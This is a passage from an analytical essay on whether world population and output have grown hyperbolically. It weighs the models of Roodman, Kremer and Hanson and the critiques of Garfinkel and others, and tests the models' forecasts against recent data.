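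His main tool is a graph of 1/N, where N is the population. If growth is hyperbolic with a B of 1, the graph is a straight line that falls to zero at the date when population would become infinite. Exponential growth would instead give a curve that flattens out and never reaches zero. On his later curve, once the exponential term stops mattering, population is roughly 263 billion divided by the years left until 2030. It passes 1 billion with 263 years left, 2 billion with about 132 and 4 billion with about 66, so 1/N halves whenever the time left halves.

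Plotting the reciprocal of population makes recent errors look small. Yakovenko's hyperbolic curve gives 3.54 billion people for 1960, 17% above the count. On the graph, that gap is barely visible, at 0.05 on an axis where the value for 1700 is 1.6. Population growth in the three centuries after 1700 was less closely hyperbolic than the straight line suggests.

The date at which the formula gives an infinite population is also uncertain. According to Yakovenko, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had earlier fitted data up to 2000 using assumed dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. The best-fitting exponents, equivalent to k in the 1960 formula, were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. A later date with a larger exponent fits about as well as an earlier date with a smaller one. Yakovenko chose 2030 because his method of bending the curve after 2000 works only with an early date.

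He attributes the change around 1700 to fossil fuels. Between 1700 and 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population, by 17.7 parts per million for every extra billion people. This is weak evidence that fossil fuels caused the change, because more people would have burned more fuel whatever had made the population grow.

### The predicted peak in 2030

To keep the curve from reaching infinity, Yakovenko replaces 2030 − t, the number of years left until 2030, with √((2030 − t)² + 32²). This quantity never falls below 32, so population peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion. He argues that growth can't keep speeding up once it happens on the scale of a human lifetime, which is a reason to expect a slowdown but doesn't imply a peak. The predicted fall to 5.8 billion by 2062 comes from choosing a formula that is symmetric around 2030.

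Yakovenko's prediction that world population will peak around 2030 is already failing. Statistics Times puts the population at 8.23 billion in mid-2025, and it has since grown by about 100 million. The growth rate is a fairer test than the level because he fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's. His curve implies growth of about 0.34% a year in mid-2026, compared with a UN-based rate of 0.83%.

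Recent births have been lower than the UN expected. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) reports that China has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024. That gap is far too small to produce a peak in 2030. Even in the UN's low-birth-rate scenario, according to Wood Mackenzie, population rises to 8.9 billion in 2053. The United Nations' *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024) gives a central projection of a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

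Fitting a different curve can give a very different peak. Bradshaw (2026) fitted a model in which growth slows as population rises to data from only the period when growth was already slowing, and got a maximum of 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076. That is at least 3 billion higher than Yakovenko's peak and nearly four decades later. The UN instead projects population from births, deaths and the number of women of childbearing age, which largely determine population over the next few years.

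## World output since 10,000 BCE and what its trend predicts

Testing whether world output also grew hyperbolically requires estimates of income per person, which nobody recorded for most of history. The economic historian Angus Maddison spent much of his career producing these estimates. His world averages cover the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, and become frequent only in the 20th century.

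Some of the early figures are closer to assumptions than measurements. Brad DeLong describes Maddison's method in a 1998 paper, which the Washington Center for Equitable Growth reprinted as *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014). For 1500 to 1820, Maddison assumed that incomes stayed constant in Asia and Africa, and grew by 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe and 0.2% a year in Western Europe.

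### How the series reach back to prehistory

DeLong extended Maddison's figures to one million BCE by inferring incomes from population growth. Between the early 19th century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. DeLong assumed that this relationship had always held, as it would in a Malthusian economy. A well-fed preindustrial population can grow by about 2.5% a year, but the world's population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345 CE, so most people must have been close to subsistence. On his fitted line, annual income per person is about $80 higher with 0.07% population growth than with none. Skeletons also provide evidence of poverty. Men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 inches both before farming and today.

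DeLong also multiplied growth since 1800 by four. He estimates that three-quarters of world spending now goes to kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and Maddison's method does not account for this wider choice. He calls the adjustment somewhat arbitrary and also publishes a series without it.

Roodman rejects both steps. The link between income and population growth comes from a period when the world was leaving the Malthusian economy, so it may not hold for the millennia before. It also failed a test when Maddison later published estimates for earlier dates. DeLong's method implied that income rose from $404 in the year 1 to $494 in 1000, whereas Maddison estimated that it fell slightly, from $467 to $453. As for new goods, Roodman points out that their quality and variety improved before 1800 too, by amounts he cannot measure.

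Roodman's own series uses Maddison's incomes from the year 1 onward and a subsistence income of $400 for 10,000 BCE and earlier. Before 1500, he fills the gaps by assuming that income moved in step with population. For example, the only evidence about 1000 BCE itself in that date's entry is a population estimate of 50 million. On a logarithmic scale, that is 68% of the way from the 4 million people of 10,000 BCE to the 168 million of the year 1, so Roodman puts income 68% of the way from $400 to $467, at $444. Multiplying by population gives a GWP of $22.2 billion, compared with $20 billion if income had stayed at $400.

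This method can get the direction of change wrong over shorter periods. Historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because each survivor had more land, but world income in Roodman's series falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

Fitting a hyperbola to ancient GWP therefore mostly repeats the fit to ancient population. The GWP series adds much more information after 1820, when income per person began to rise quickly.

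### History as one path among many

Kremer's regressions treat the error in each interval as a separate accident. In a hyperbolic world, accidents have lasting effects. A plague that halves output also slows growth for centuries afterwards, because growth depends on the level of output. An early invention has the opposite effect. Roodman wanted a model in which such events carry forward, and borrowed the mathematics from finance, where analysts use it to describe prices that move randomly at every moment. In simplified form, his equation is:

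growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is GWP. The first term is the hyperbolic equation, with its scale exponent B. The second, δ, is the constant rate at which the economy's productive capacity is lost if nobody renews it, and it is negative in all his fits. The third is a random disturbance, good or bad, at every instant. Each simulation of the full equation produces a different history, whereas the first term alone produces a single curve.

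Roodman used his model with its fitted parameters to simulate 20 histories, starting from the actual GWP of 10,000 BCE. GWP reached infinity by 3000 BCE in one simulation and had still not done so by 5000 CE in others. He imagines that in the early one somebody invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and other breakthroughs followed. The actual record stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of such simulations. This gives the model only limited support, because the simulations spread over thousands of years and he had fitted the model to the same record.

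Roodman's more careful treatment of randomness makes the estimates more precise. He generated artificial histories with a known B, then estimated B from each. His method's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for a regression like Kremer's.

### The estimates

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series, two starting in one million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. For each starting date, one version includes every annual figure after 1950, and the other includes only one per decade, plus 2019. In the table, "explosion" means the point at which simulated output becomes infinite. Half of the simulated paths that start from 2019 explode before the median year.

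| Data | B (standard error) | Median explosion year (standard error) | Chance of never exploding, judged from the first date |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9 years) | 98% |
| From 1 million BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7 years) | 61% |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14 years) | 15% |
| From 10,000 BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8 years) | close to 0 |

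He mildly prefers the last version. It leaves out the time before language, when ideas may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who had them. It also leaves out most of the short-term ups and downs since 1950. A poor year followed by a recovery looks like fast growth from a low level, which pulls the estimate of B down even if the long-run tendency to accelerate is unchanged.

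That is a reasonable argument, but using annual data instead moves the median explosion date from 2047 to 2073. The annual figures are also the best-measured part of the series, and they cover the decades when growth stopped accelerating.

In all four versions, a statistical test firmly rejects exponential growth, defined as a single average growth rate for the whole period with random shocks around it. Few people would defend that model, since growth was faster in the 20th century than in the Bronze Age. The test does not compare hyperbolic growth with a series of jumps between steady rates.

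The model can establish little about whether modern growth was inevitable, as the final column shows. The million-year series begins with a GWP of $50 million, which by the first set of estimates is too small for new investment to outpace losses. Only one of 99 simulated histories from that point took off. From 10,000 BCE, the preferred estimates make a takeoff almost certain, but annual data give a 15% chance of no takeoff, with a standard error of 55 percentage points.

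Under the preferred fit, the chance of no explosion from 2019 onward is about 1 in 10^69. That figure holds only if the equation still describes the world economy. If the forecast fails, by far the most likely reason is that the equation no longer applies.

The same model gives inconsistent dates when Roodman applies it to other series. The median explosion date is 2175 for population, 2028 for world income per person and 2065 for income per person in France, which he uses to represent the frontier. Output is population times income per person, so the dates cannot all be right. Roodman considers the model less suitable for population and incomes than for GWP. When the simulations start in 10,000 BCE, the typical path for either income series explodes before 6600 BCE. His B for population, 0.56, is about half of Kremer's 1.03. Roodman's data include almost 30 more years of slowing population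 growth, which probably explains part of the gap.

If all the other inputs to production grow along with output, the preferred B of 0.55 corresponds to a β of about 0.8, where β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of technology then makes the next 1% improvement take about 1.7 times as much research, compared with 16 times on his estimate for the United States. He concludes that ideas may have become harder to find in recent decades, but that the longer record shows no clear trend.

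### How well earlier data predicted later output

When a curve is fitted to the whole record, the events it seems to explain were used to fit it. For a fairer test, Roodman took 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, fitted the model only to the data before each one, and checked where actual output fell among the simulated paths. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles.

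When Roodman's model was fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. The results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data by then included the early Industrial Revolution. All four results from 1990 onward were low. Roodman takes the high results as a strong sign that 19th-century growth broke with the past, and the low ones as a sign that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history implied.

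The table below shows the pattern in growth rates. It compares the expected growth rate at the start of each period with average growth over the period. The expected rates come from the equation with his preferred estimates.

| Period | Growth implied at the start (% a year) | Actual average growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
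| 1700–1820 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1950–1970 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 1970–1990 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 1990–2010 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

Actual growth was slower than the curve until 1700, much faster from 1870 to 1970, and slower again after 1990. A B of 0.55 is an average of these different periods. The Industrial Revolution looks like a small deviation from the smooth line Roodman draws through 12,000 years because his graph puts both output and the time left until 2047 on logarithmic scales, which shrink large differences.

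The forecast date has also moved later as data were added. The median explosion year was 2031 with data through 2000 and 2047 with data through 2019. DeLong's series, which also ends in 2000, gave a median of 2022.

### From 2019 to 2026

Roodman dated the paper June 2020 and posted it to a public preprint archive in May 2026, with data still ending in 2019. Because he did not fit his model to data from after 2019, those years can be used to test its predictions.

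On a hyperbolic curve, output is proportional to the number of years left before it reaches infinity, raised to the power −1/B. With infinity projected for 2047, 28 years were left in 2019 and 21 in 2026. World output should therefore have grown by a factor of (28/21)^(1/0.552), or about 1.68, over those seven years, an average of 7.7% a year.

For comparison, actual world output fell by 2.7% in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and then grew by 6.7%, 3.8%, 3.3% and 3.4% in the next four years, according to the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) reports the IMF's October figures as 3.5% for 2025 and a forecast 3.1% for 2026. Together these make an increase of about 23% over the seven years, or 3.0% a year.

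The pandemic explains only a little of the shortfall. Growth averaged 4.0% a year even when 2020 is excluded and the 2021 rebound is kept. The rebound itself was slightly slower than the 7.1% that the curve predicts for 2021. The gap is due to widen in 2027, when the curve predicts 9.2% and the IMF expects 3.4%.

These seven years do not refute the model on its own terms, because its random shocks are so large that it gives roughly a one in six chance of growth this slow. At the 2019 level of output, the shocks have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points a year, which implies that world output should fall in about one year out of four. But in Roodman's series it fell only once between 1950 and 2019, by 0.7% in 2009. Roodman chose the formula for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misjudge how random history has been. A model with more realistic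 shocks for the modern economy would give a much lower chance of seven years at 3.0% growth.

The slow growth has also delayed the projected explosion. With Roodman's estimates unchanged, starting the calculation from 2026 output moves the median explosion year from 2047 to about 2051. This still assumes that growth will immediately jump to more than 7% a year, because the equation predicts growth from the level of output, not from its recent growth rate. If growth instead starts at its actual rate of 3.1% and begins accelerating now along a smooth curve with the same B, output reaches infinity after 1/(0.552 × 0.031) years, or 58 years, in about 2084.

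### What Roodman makes of it

Roodman presents the projection as an "outside view", a forecast based on how often something has happened before, and contrasts it with an "inside view" based on the details of the present case. The inside view is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, as population growth slows and poorer countries have less catching up left to do. The long record of steady income growth in the United States makes this seem natural to assume. He argues that forecasters should consider both views and let neither dominate.

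He finds the steady growth the harder of the two to explain. When every input responds to output, theory predicts acceleration or decline. Economists can explain steady income growth by steady population growth, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in income growth. He therefore cannot rule out that two centuries of steady growth are a pause. This argument is weaker than it looks, because research depends on the number of researchers, which can grow faster than the population for a long time, so frontier growth could stay steady while population growth declined.

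The projection conflicts with physics and with the recent record, so Roodman looks for what the equation omits. He points to delays in spreading inventions, limits on energy, and people's ability to change course. The model holds fixed how an economy divides its output between consumption and investment, and the rate at which production damages the environment. Holding them fixed may matter little in a model that settles into steady growth, but people would surely change them if output were doubling every year or resources were collapsing.

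He draws a conclusion about stability rather than a date. A system that grows faster as it gets larger can grow or shrink a great deal, so he thinks economists who assume steady growth underestimate the chance of both a surge and a collapse. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a surge, and also lists it among the possible causes of a collapse, along with environmental damage, pandemics and nuclear winter.

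The evidence for a surge is stronger than the evidence for a collapse. He fitted the model to data that show past acceleration, but the collapse comes from a separate simulation in which he chose how quickly production would use up natural resources. The case for another surge also depends on whether the old feedback still operates. GWP is the only variable in the fitted equation, so in the model a dollar of output has the same effect on future growth whether it supports more people, as in the Malthusian loop, or makes existing people richer.

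## Doubts about the ancient figures and the case for separate jumps

Kremer and Roodman fitted their curves to population figures for millennia from which no counts survive. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel writes that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE ultimately derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he doubts that it had already been accelerating for thousands of years, because he found almost no evidence of this.

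### Where the figures come from

The economist Timothy Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones produced the 1978 atlas that Kremer relied on. For Burma, they list a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 on, yet they give populations back to 400 BCE. They assigned the same growth between the years 1 and 1000 to 35% of countries. Where they had no evidence, they tended to judge how many people an economy of that kind could support. For the time before 10,000 BCE, they relied partly on how densely gorillas live today, according to Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*

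Other datasets provide little independent check. Newberry compared six and found that most authors had adjusted their predecessors' numbers. The HYDE database, which climate modelers use, is essentially identical to the atlas until the mid-20th century. Roodman notes that published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence that the totals are right, because authors borrow from one another.

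Kremer's defence that errors in the ancient population figures would weaken his result holds only if the errors were random, and Guinnane shows that they were not. McEvedy and Jones preferred their figure for the year 1 partly because it fitted the "exponentially rising curve" that they believed everyone accepted. Caldwell and Schindlmayr had earlier called this "a dangerous circularity."

It is hard to tell which way this biases Kremer's result. If the atlas's figures are based on a constant growth rate, they would hide any real acceleration. But the atlas also uses a lower figure for the year 1 than an earlier author did, which reduces measured growth before that date and raises it afterwards, making growth appear to accelerate.

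### What an error in the year 1 does

HYDE's compilers put the uncertainty of their population figures at ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for the year 1, ±25% for 1700, ±5% for 1900 and ±1% for 2000. They do not give the probability that the true population falls within these ranges. Taken literally, the range for 10,000 BCE runs from zero to twice the estimate.

A much smaller error would reverse the trend. Kremer's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. The average growth rate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later population to the earlier one, divided by the number of years between them. For the first period, this gives ln(170/4)/10,000, or 0.037% a year. The table repeats the calculation with the year-1 figure divided and multiplied by 1.5.

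| Population in the year 1 | Growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE (% a year) | Growth, 1 to 1500 (% a year) | Later rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033 | 0.088 | 2.6 |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037 | 0.061 | 1.6 |
| 255 million | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.8 |

The later rate changes far more because the same error is spread over 1,500 years instead of 10,000. If there were 255 million people in the year 1, growth slowed afterwards. The two rates are equal if the true figure was about 231 million, 36% above Kremer's.

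Paul Christiano, who expects growth to accelerate again, accepted this point in his comments on Garfinkel's post. He replied that it removes only part of the evidence, because growth was still slower before 10,000 BCE than in the farming era, and slower in the farming era than after 1500. That is true, but a few separate jumps would produce the same pattern.

Garfinkel also estimated the scale exponent B from population data that stop in 1700, getting values from about −0.2 to 0.5. He left out the later data because they cannot distinguish between the two theories. Even a population that stayed constant until 1700 and then grew by a steady 2% a year would give a B above zero. When he gave long intervals more weight, the estimate was usually above zero, but mainly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began.

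Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's simple model, even though any B above zero sends the curve to infinity. Garfinkel agreed. His range for B excludes 1 but extends almost to Roodman's estimate of 0.55. The figures before 1700 count against growth being strictly proportional to population, but they don't show whether growth was exponential or hyperbolic with a smaller B.

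Roodman tested how much errors in the old data affect his forecast by shifting every GWP figure down, then up, by an amount based on HYDE's uncertainty. This cut output in the year 1 to 47% of his estimate or raised it to 2.1 times his estimate, but barely changed recent figures. B changed from 0.55 to 0.49 or 0.62, and the median explosion year moved from 2047 to 2050 or 2043.

Roodman's test shows that his forecast hardly depends on whether the ancient economy was generally larger or smaller than he assumed. It does not show that growth accelerated before 1700, because he moved all the figures in the same direction, whereas the trend in the table reverses when only one of them is wrong.

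### Counting people by their rubbish

Archaeologists also estimate past populations from radiocarbon dates. Living things absorb radioactive carbon-14, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can date charcoal, bone or seeds by how much is left. A larger population should leave more of this material. Each date is a probability distribution over a range of years, and researchers add up the distributions from thousands of samples. The height of the resulting curve indicates how large the population was relative to other periods, but not the number of people.

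*Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest* lists three biases that the archaeologist John Rick identified in this method: creation, preservation and investigation.

Preservation bias arises because older remains have had longer to rot or erode. If 0.01% of the surviving material disappears each year, a constant population will seem to grow by 0.01% a year, about a quarter of the growth rate usually estimated for the ten millennia before the year 1. Researchers can correct for the loss, though *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* acknowledges that not everyone accepts the standard correction.

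Investigation bias arises because archaeologists date some sites more thoroughly than others. A wealthy project may date many samples from one site, while a hurried rescue dig dates one or two from a site just as large. Researchers often merge dates that are close in time from the same site, but this gives a town and a hamlet equal weight. *Modifiable reporting unit problems and time series of long-term human activity* describes a comparison between merged dates and counts of dwellings, which agreed in general but differed significantly in their short-term rates of change. This is a serious weakness here, since the dispute is about growth rates.

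Creation bias concerns how much datable waste people produce. Waste grows more slowly than population, so the curves understate growth. If that relationship stayed constant, it would not hide an acceleration. But people who take up farming or settle in villages may leave more or less waste per person than before, which is why Christiano distrusts the method.

In the regional studies that Garfinkel read, population typically rose in a short burst and then levelled off or fell. The archaeologists often linked the burst to the start of intensive farming in that region. Christiano answered that continuous growth with large random shocks produces similar graphs, and that the supposed turning point was a different event in each region. Garfinkel gives about a one in three chance that radiocarbon data are almost useless for settling the question.

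Later work has found feedback within the bursts. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, analysed eight regions on six continents and fitted this equation to their periods of expansion:

growth rate = R − c·x − w/x

Here x is population and R is the highest possible growth rate. The term w/x shrinks as people become numerous enough to help one another, so growth speeds up at first. The term c·x measures competition for resources, which eventually slows growth. Each region went through five to ten waves of faster and slower growth.

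This supports the idea that more people can mean faster growth, but not that the effect accumulated over 12,000 years. The growth rate in the equation can never exceed R, so population never reaches infinity. The method also makes the finding more likely, because Lima and colleagues picked out periods of expansion from the same curves, and an expansion that starts from little or no growth must speed up at first, whatever caused it.

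Some of the waves may have had an outside cause. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* reconstructs population growth between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago and finds synchronized cycles of several centuries on all six inhabited continents. People in Australia and Europe were not exchanging inventions, so a common influence such as climate is a more natural explanation for the shared timing than local feedback. In Europe, growth followed the stability of the climate much more closely than its average state.

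### The Industrial Revolution as a single change

Garfinkel leans toward what he calls a phase transition, in which something that had held growth back disappeared, or a new feedback began, and a slow-growing economy became a fast-growing one over a few centuries. He gives the example of the economic historian Robert Allen's account of Britain, where expanding trade raised wages while coal was unusually cheap, so it paid to invent machines that saved labour by burning fuel. In this account, manufacturing and trade also made more people literate and numerate, and growth eventually came to depend on invention.

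He has several reasons for taking such accounts seriously. China had about 30 times as many people as Britain and comparable technology, but Britain produced most of the key inventions. South Korea's economy may have grown ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, which shows how strongly institutions can hold growth back. Before fossil fuels, almost all energy came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood. In China between 200 and 1800, growth seems to have come largely from new crops, reclaimed land and wider markets, and little from better machines.

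The comparison with China is a weaker objection to Kremer's theory than it looks, because the theory applies to everyone who shares ideas, not to single countries. The evidence about crops and land is a stronger objection, because it suggests that invention was not the main source of growth while the feedback was supposedly building up.

Christiano replies that if growth depended on many things, such as energy, institutions, education and attitudes to commerce, and each changed at a different time, it would accelerate smoothly. A jump requires them to change together, and Garfinkel doesn't fully explain why they would. Garfinkel answers that they did change within the same few centuries, probably because some helped cause others. He also concedes that coal mattered little before the 19th century, by which time growth had already sped up.

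Another commenter, the economic historian Anton Howes, adds that output figures can miss technological progress. A great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming. Smooth output figures could therefore hide sudden changes in technology.

Garfinkel concludes only that a phase transition is at least about as plausible as noisy hyperbolic growth. His critique removes most of the support that pre-industrial data gave the hyperbola, but does not show that a jump took place.

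### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, turned the idea of jumps into a model. Each mode is an economy that grows exponentially at its own fixed rate. A faster one starts out tiny inside a slower one and eventually outgrows it. In the simplest version, world output is the sum of the modes. In the version Hanson prefers, two modes x and y combine as:

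output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is a plain sum. Larger values of a make the switch between modes more sudden, and values near 0 make it very gradual. The table gives his estimates from the May 2000 revision, which uses data starting in two million BCE.

| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Became largest | Doubling time, preferred version | Became largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | from the start | 224,000 years | from the start |
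| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions fit much better than a hyperbola, with an average error of under 2% compared with 10%. They are also more flexible, with eight adjustable parameters each, while a hyperbola has at most three. Christiano argues that extra parameters should count against a model, and that three exponentials fit the period after 1500 especially badly.

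Hanson's own results support Christiano's argument. Three modes added together fitted visibly worse, so Hanson needed either the unnamed mode, which has no obvious historical meaning, or a very slow transition to industry. The argument therefore counts against three steady growth rates with sharp breaks between them, but it does not rule out a transition that lasted centuries. Garfinkel replies that such a transition need not look like a sum of exponentials, and that population figures for 1500 to 1800 are still partly guesswork. The arrival of crops from the Americas, a one-time event, also raised population in those centuries.

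The evidence is weakest for the hunting mode. It consists of two early population estimates, and Roodman found problems with both. One, based on genetics, is an estimate of the breeding population from which modern people descend, not of everyone alive at the time. The other puts the population at half a million, but multiplying the area by the density given in its source yields 9.65 million.

Hunter-gatherer populations could also grow much faster than the model's average. *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists* (Bettinger 2016) describes radiocarbon evidence that hunter-gatherers in Wyoming and Colorado grew about as fast as farmers between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. They cannot have done so for long stretches everywhere, because at 0.04% a year a population would grow by a factor of more than 10^17 in 100,000 years. Long periods of stagnation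 or decline must have cancelled out most of the growth, which fits Garfinkel's picture of a disorderly past better than it fits a single mode of slow, steady growth.

Recent growth has been slower than Hanson's preferred version implies. When two modes are equal in size, the economy grows at the average of their rates. In this version, that happens in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5% a year, rising slowly afterwards. World output has grown by 3.0% a year since 2019. Hanson used DeLong's series with the adjustment for new goods, which is worth about 0.7 percentage points a year, but adding that gives only 3.7%. The plain sum implies growth of 4.7%, which is closer but also too fast.

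### Whether jumps make another one likely

In the preferred version, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If the next mode were faster than industry by a similar factor, the economy would double every one to three weeks. The plain sum gives a wider range of doubling times, from 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson later put the doubling time at a month or less in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* and expected the change within about a century. He acknowledged that the data on foragers and early farmers are poor.

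The forecast extrapolates from only two or three transitions, so it provides little information about timing. Hanson estimated when the next mode might arrive by assuming that industry would last through as much growth as an earlier mode had. His dates ranged from 1963 to 2162, depending on the version and which earlier mode he used, and several had already passed when he wrote.

Even so, Garfinkel suggests that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice might put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* also argues that explosive growth would remain plausible if past growth turned out to be a series of separate modes, though the case would be somewhat weaker.

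The two views differ more on the decades since 1960. On a hyperbolic path, growth should have kept speeding up, so each decade without acceleration counts against the theory. On the separate-jumps view, a growth mode can last a long time at a steady rate, so the lack of acceleration is little help in predicting when it will end.

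## Comparisons between societies that had no contact

The world as a whole has only one history, in which population and its growth rate both rose along with many other things. Even a close correlation between the two therefore cannot show that larger populations caused faster growth. Societies without contact provide a better test, because each had its own history and its own number of inventors. If technology improves at a rate unrelated to population, the larger societies should be no more advanced than the smaller ones.

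In the feedback loop, more people lead to better technology, and better technology leads to more people. Kremer compared whole continents, which tests both links together. Anthropologists who count the tools of small societies test only the first link. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested whether better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes.

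### Five regions separated by rising seas

Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, nearly ending contact between the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania. Kremer compared these five regions as they were around 1500, just after Columbus's voyage. The table uses the area Kremer gives for Flinders in his text, because his own table gives a figure ten times as large.

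| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers who used boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, none of which the Tasmanians had. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so if technology were unrelated to land area, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions that stayed inhabited, and 1 in 120 with Flinders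 included.

Kremer ranked the regions by area because better technology would itself have raised their populations by 1500, whereas no invention could enlarge a continent. If people were spread equally thinly everywhere when the seas rose, a larger region started with more inventors. His simple model then gives the density after t years in a region of area T:

density = 1 / (1/d₀ − k·T·t)

Here d₀ is the starting density and k is the amount each additional person adds to the growth rate. In a small region, k·T·t stays close to zero and density hardly changes, while in a large region k·T·t approaches 1/d₀ and density rises steeply.

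Kremer assumed a starting density of 0.031 people per km² and 11,500 years of isolation, then chose k so that the Old World would reach 4.85. The model predicts 0.031 for Tasmania, 0.034 for Australia and 0.056 for the Americas. Tasmania and Australia did stay near their starting density, but the Americas reached 0.36, more than six times the prediction. Assuming a larger population in 10,000 BCE and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region raises the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2, which is still well below the actual density.

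The value of k is a bigger problem. To fit the Old World, a billion more people must add 3.35 percentage points to annual growth, over six times the 0.52 points that Kremer found in the world population series. With 0.52, the Old World would have had only 0.036 people per km² in 1500, 18% more than at the start. Kremer attributes the gap partly to his earlier estimate, which treated the whole world as one pool of ideas, and partly to this calculation, which leaves out random shocks. The comparison between regions therefore supports a positive effect of population on growth, but implies a much larger effect than the world series does.

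### Other reasons why large continents might lead

Odds of 1 in 24 are evidence against pure coincidence, but not against explanations based on other advantages of a large landmass. In 1997 the geographer Jared Diamond argued that farming began where people found wild plants and animals worth domesticating, and that its spread depended on climate and on the size and orientation of continents. Early farmers could feed people who did not grow food, who then developed writing, science and armies. Kremer's ranking would look the same if the Old World led because it had better species to domesticate.

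Four inhabited regions are too few to separate the two explanations. Ashraf and Galor confirm that places with more domesticable species took up farming earlier. They also note that the number of these species varies mostly between world regions, so its effect is hard to distinguish from the effects of other differences between regions.

The explanations are also partly compatible, because the species available for domestication could determine when farming began and the number of people could determine how fast technology improved afterwards. Diamond's account doesn't explain the difference between Australia and Tasmania, since neither had farming, and in 1993 he attributed Tasmania's simple technology to its small population. Flinders Island is weaker evidence, because a very small group can die out through bad luck without having lost any skills.

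Kremer adds that Britain fell behind the rest of Europe after the sea cut it off around 5500 BCE, until immigrants brought farming around 4000 BCE and metalworking around 2300 BCE. But Britain was also far from where farming began, which may help explain the lag, and it was not completely isolated, since immigrants reached it.

### Whether Tasmania lost technology

Tasmania has become the main test case for the effect of population on technology. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) describes how people walked there about 34,000 years ago and lost contact with the mainland when the sea rose, between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every one 4,000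 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared.

Henrich explains the loss with a model of learning. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and most copies are worse than the original. Occasionally a learner does better, by luck or experiment, and becomes the next person to copy. The more learners there are, the more likely this is:

change in average skill per generation = spread × (0.577 + ln N) − loss

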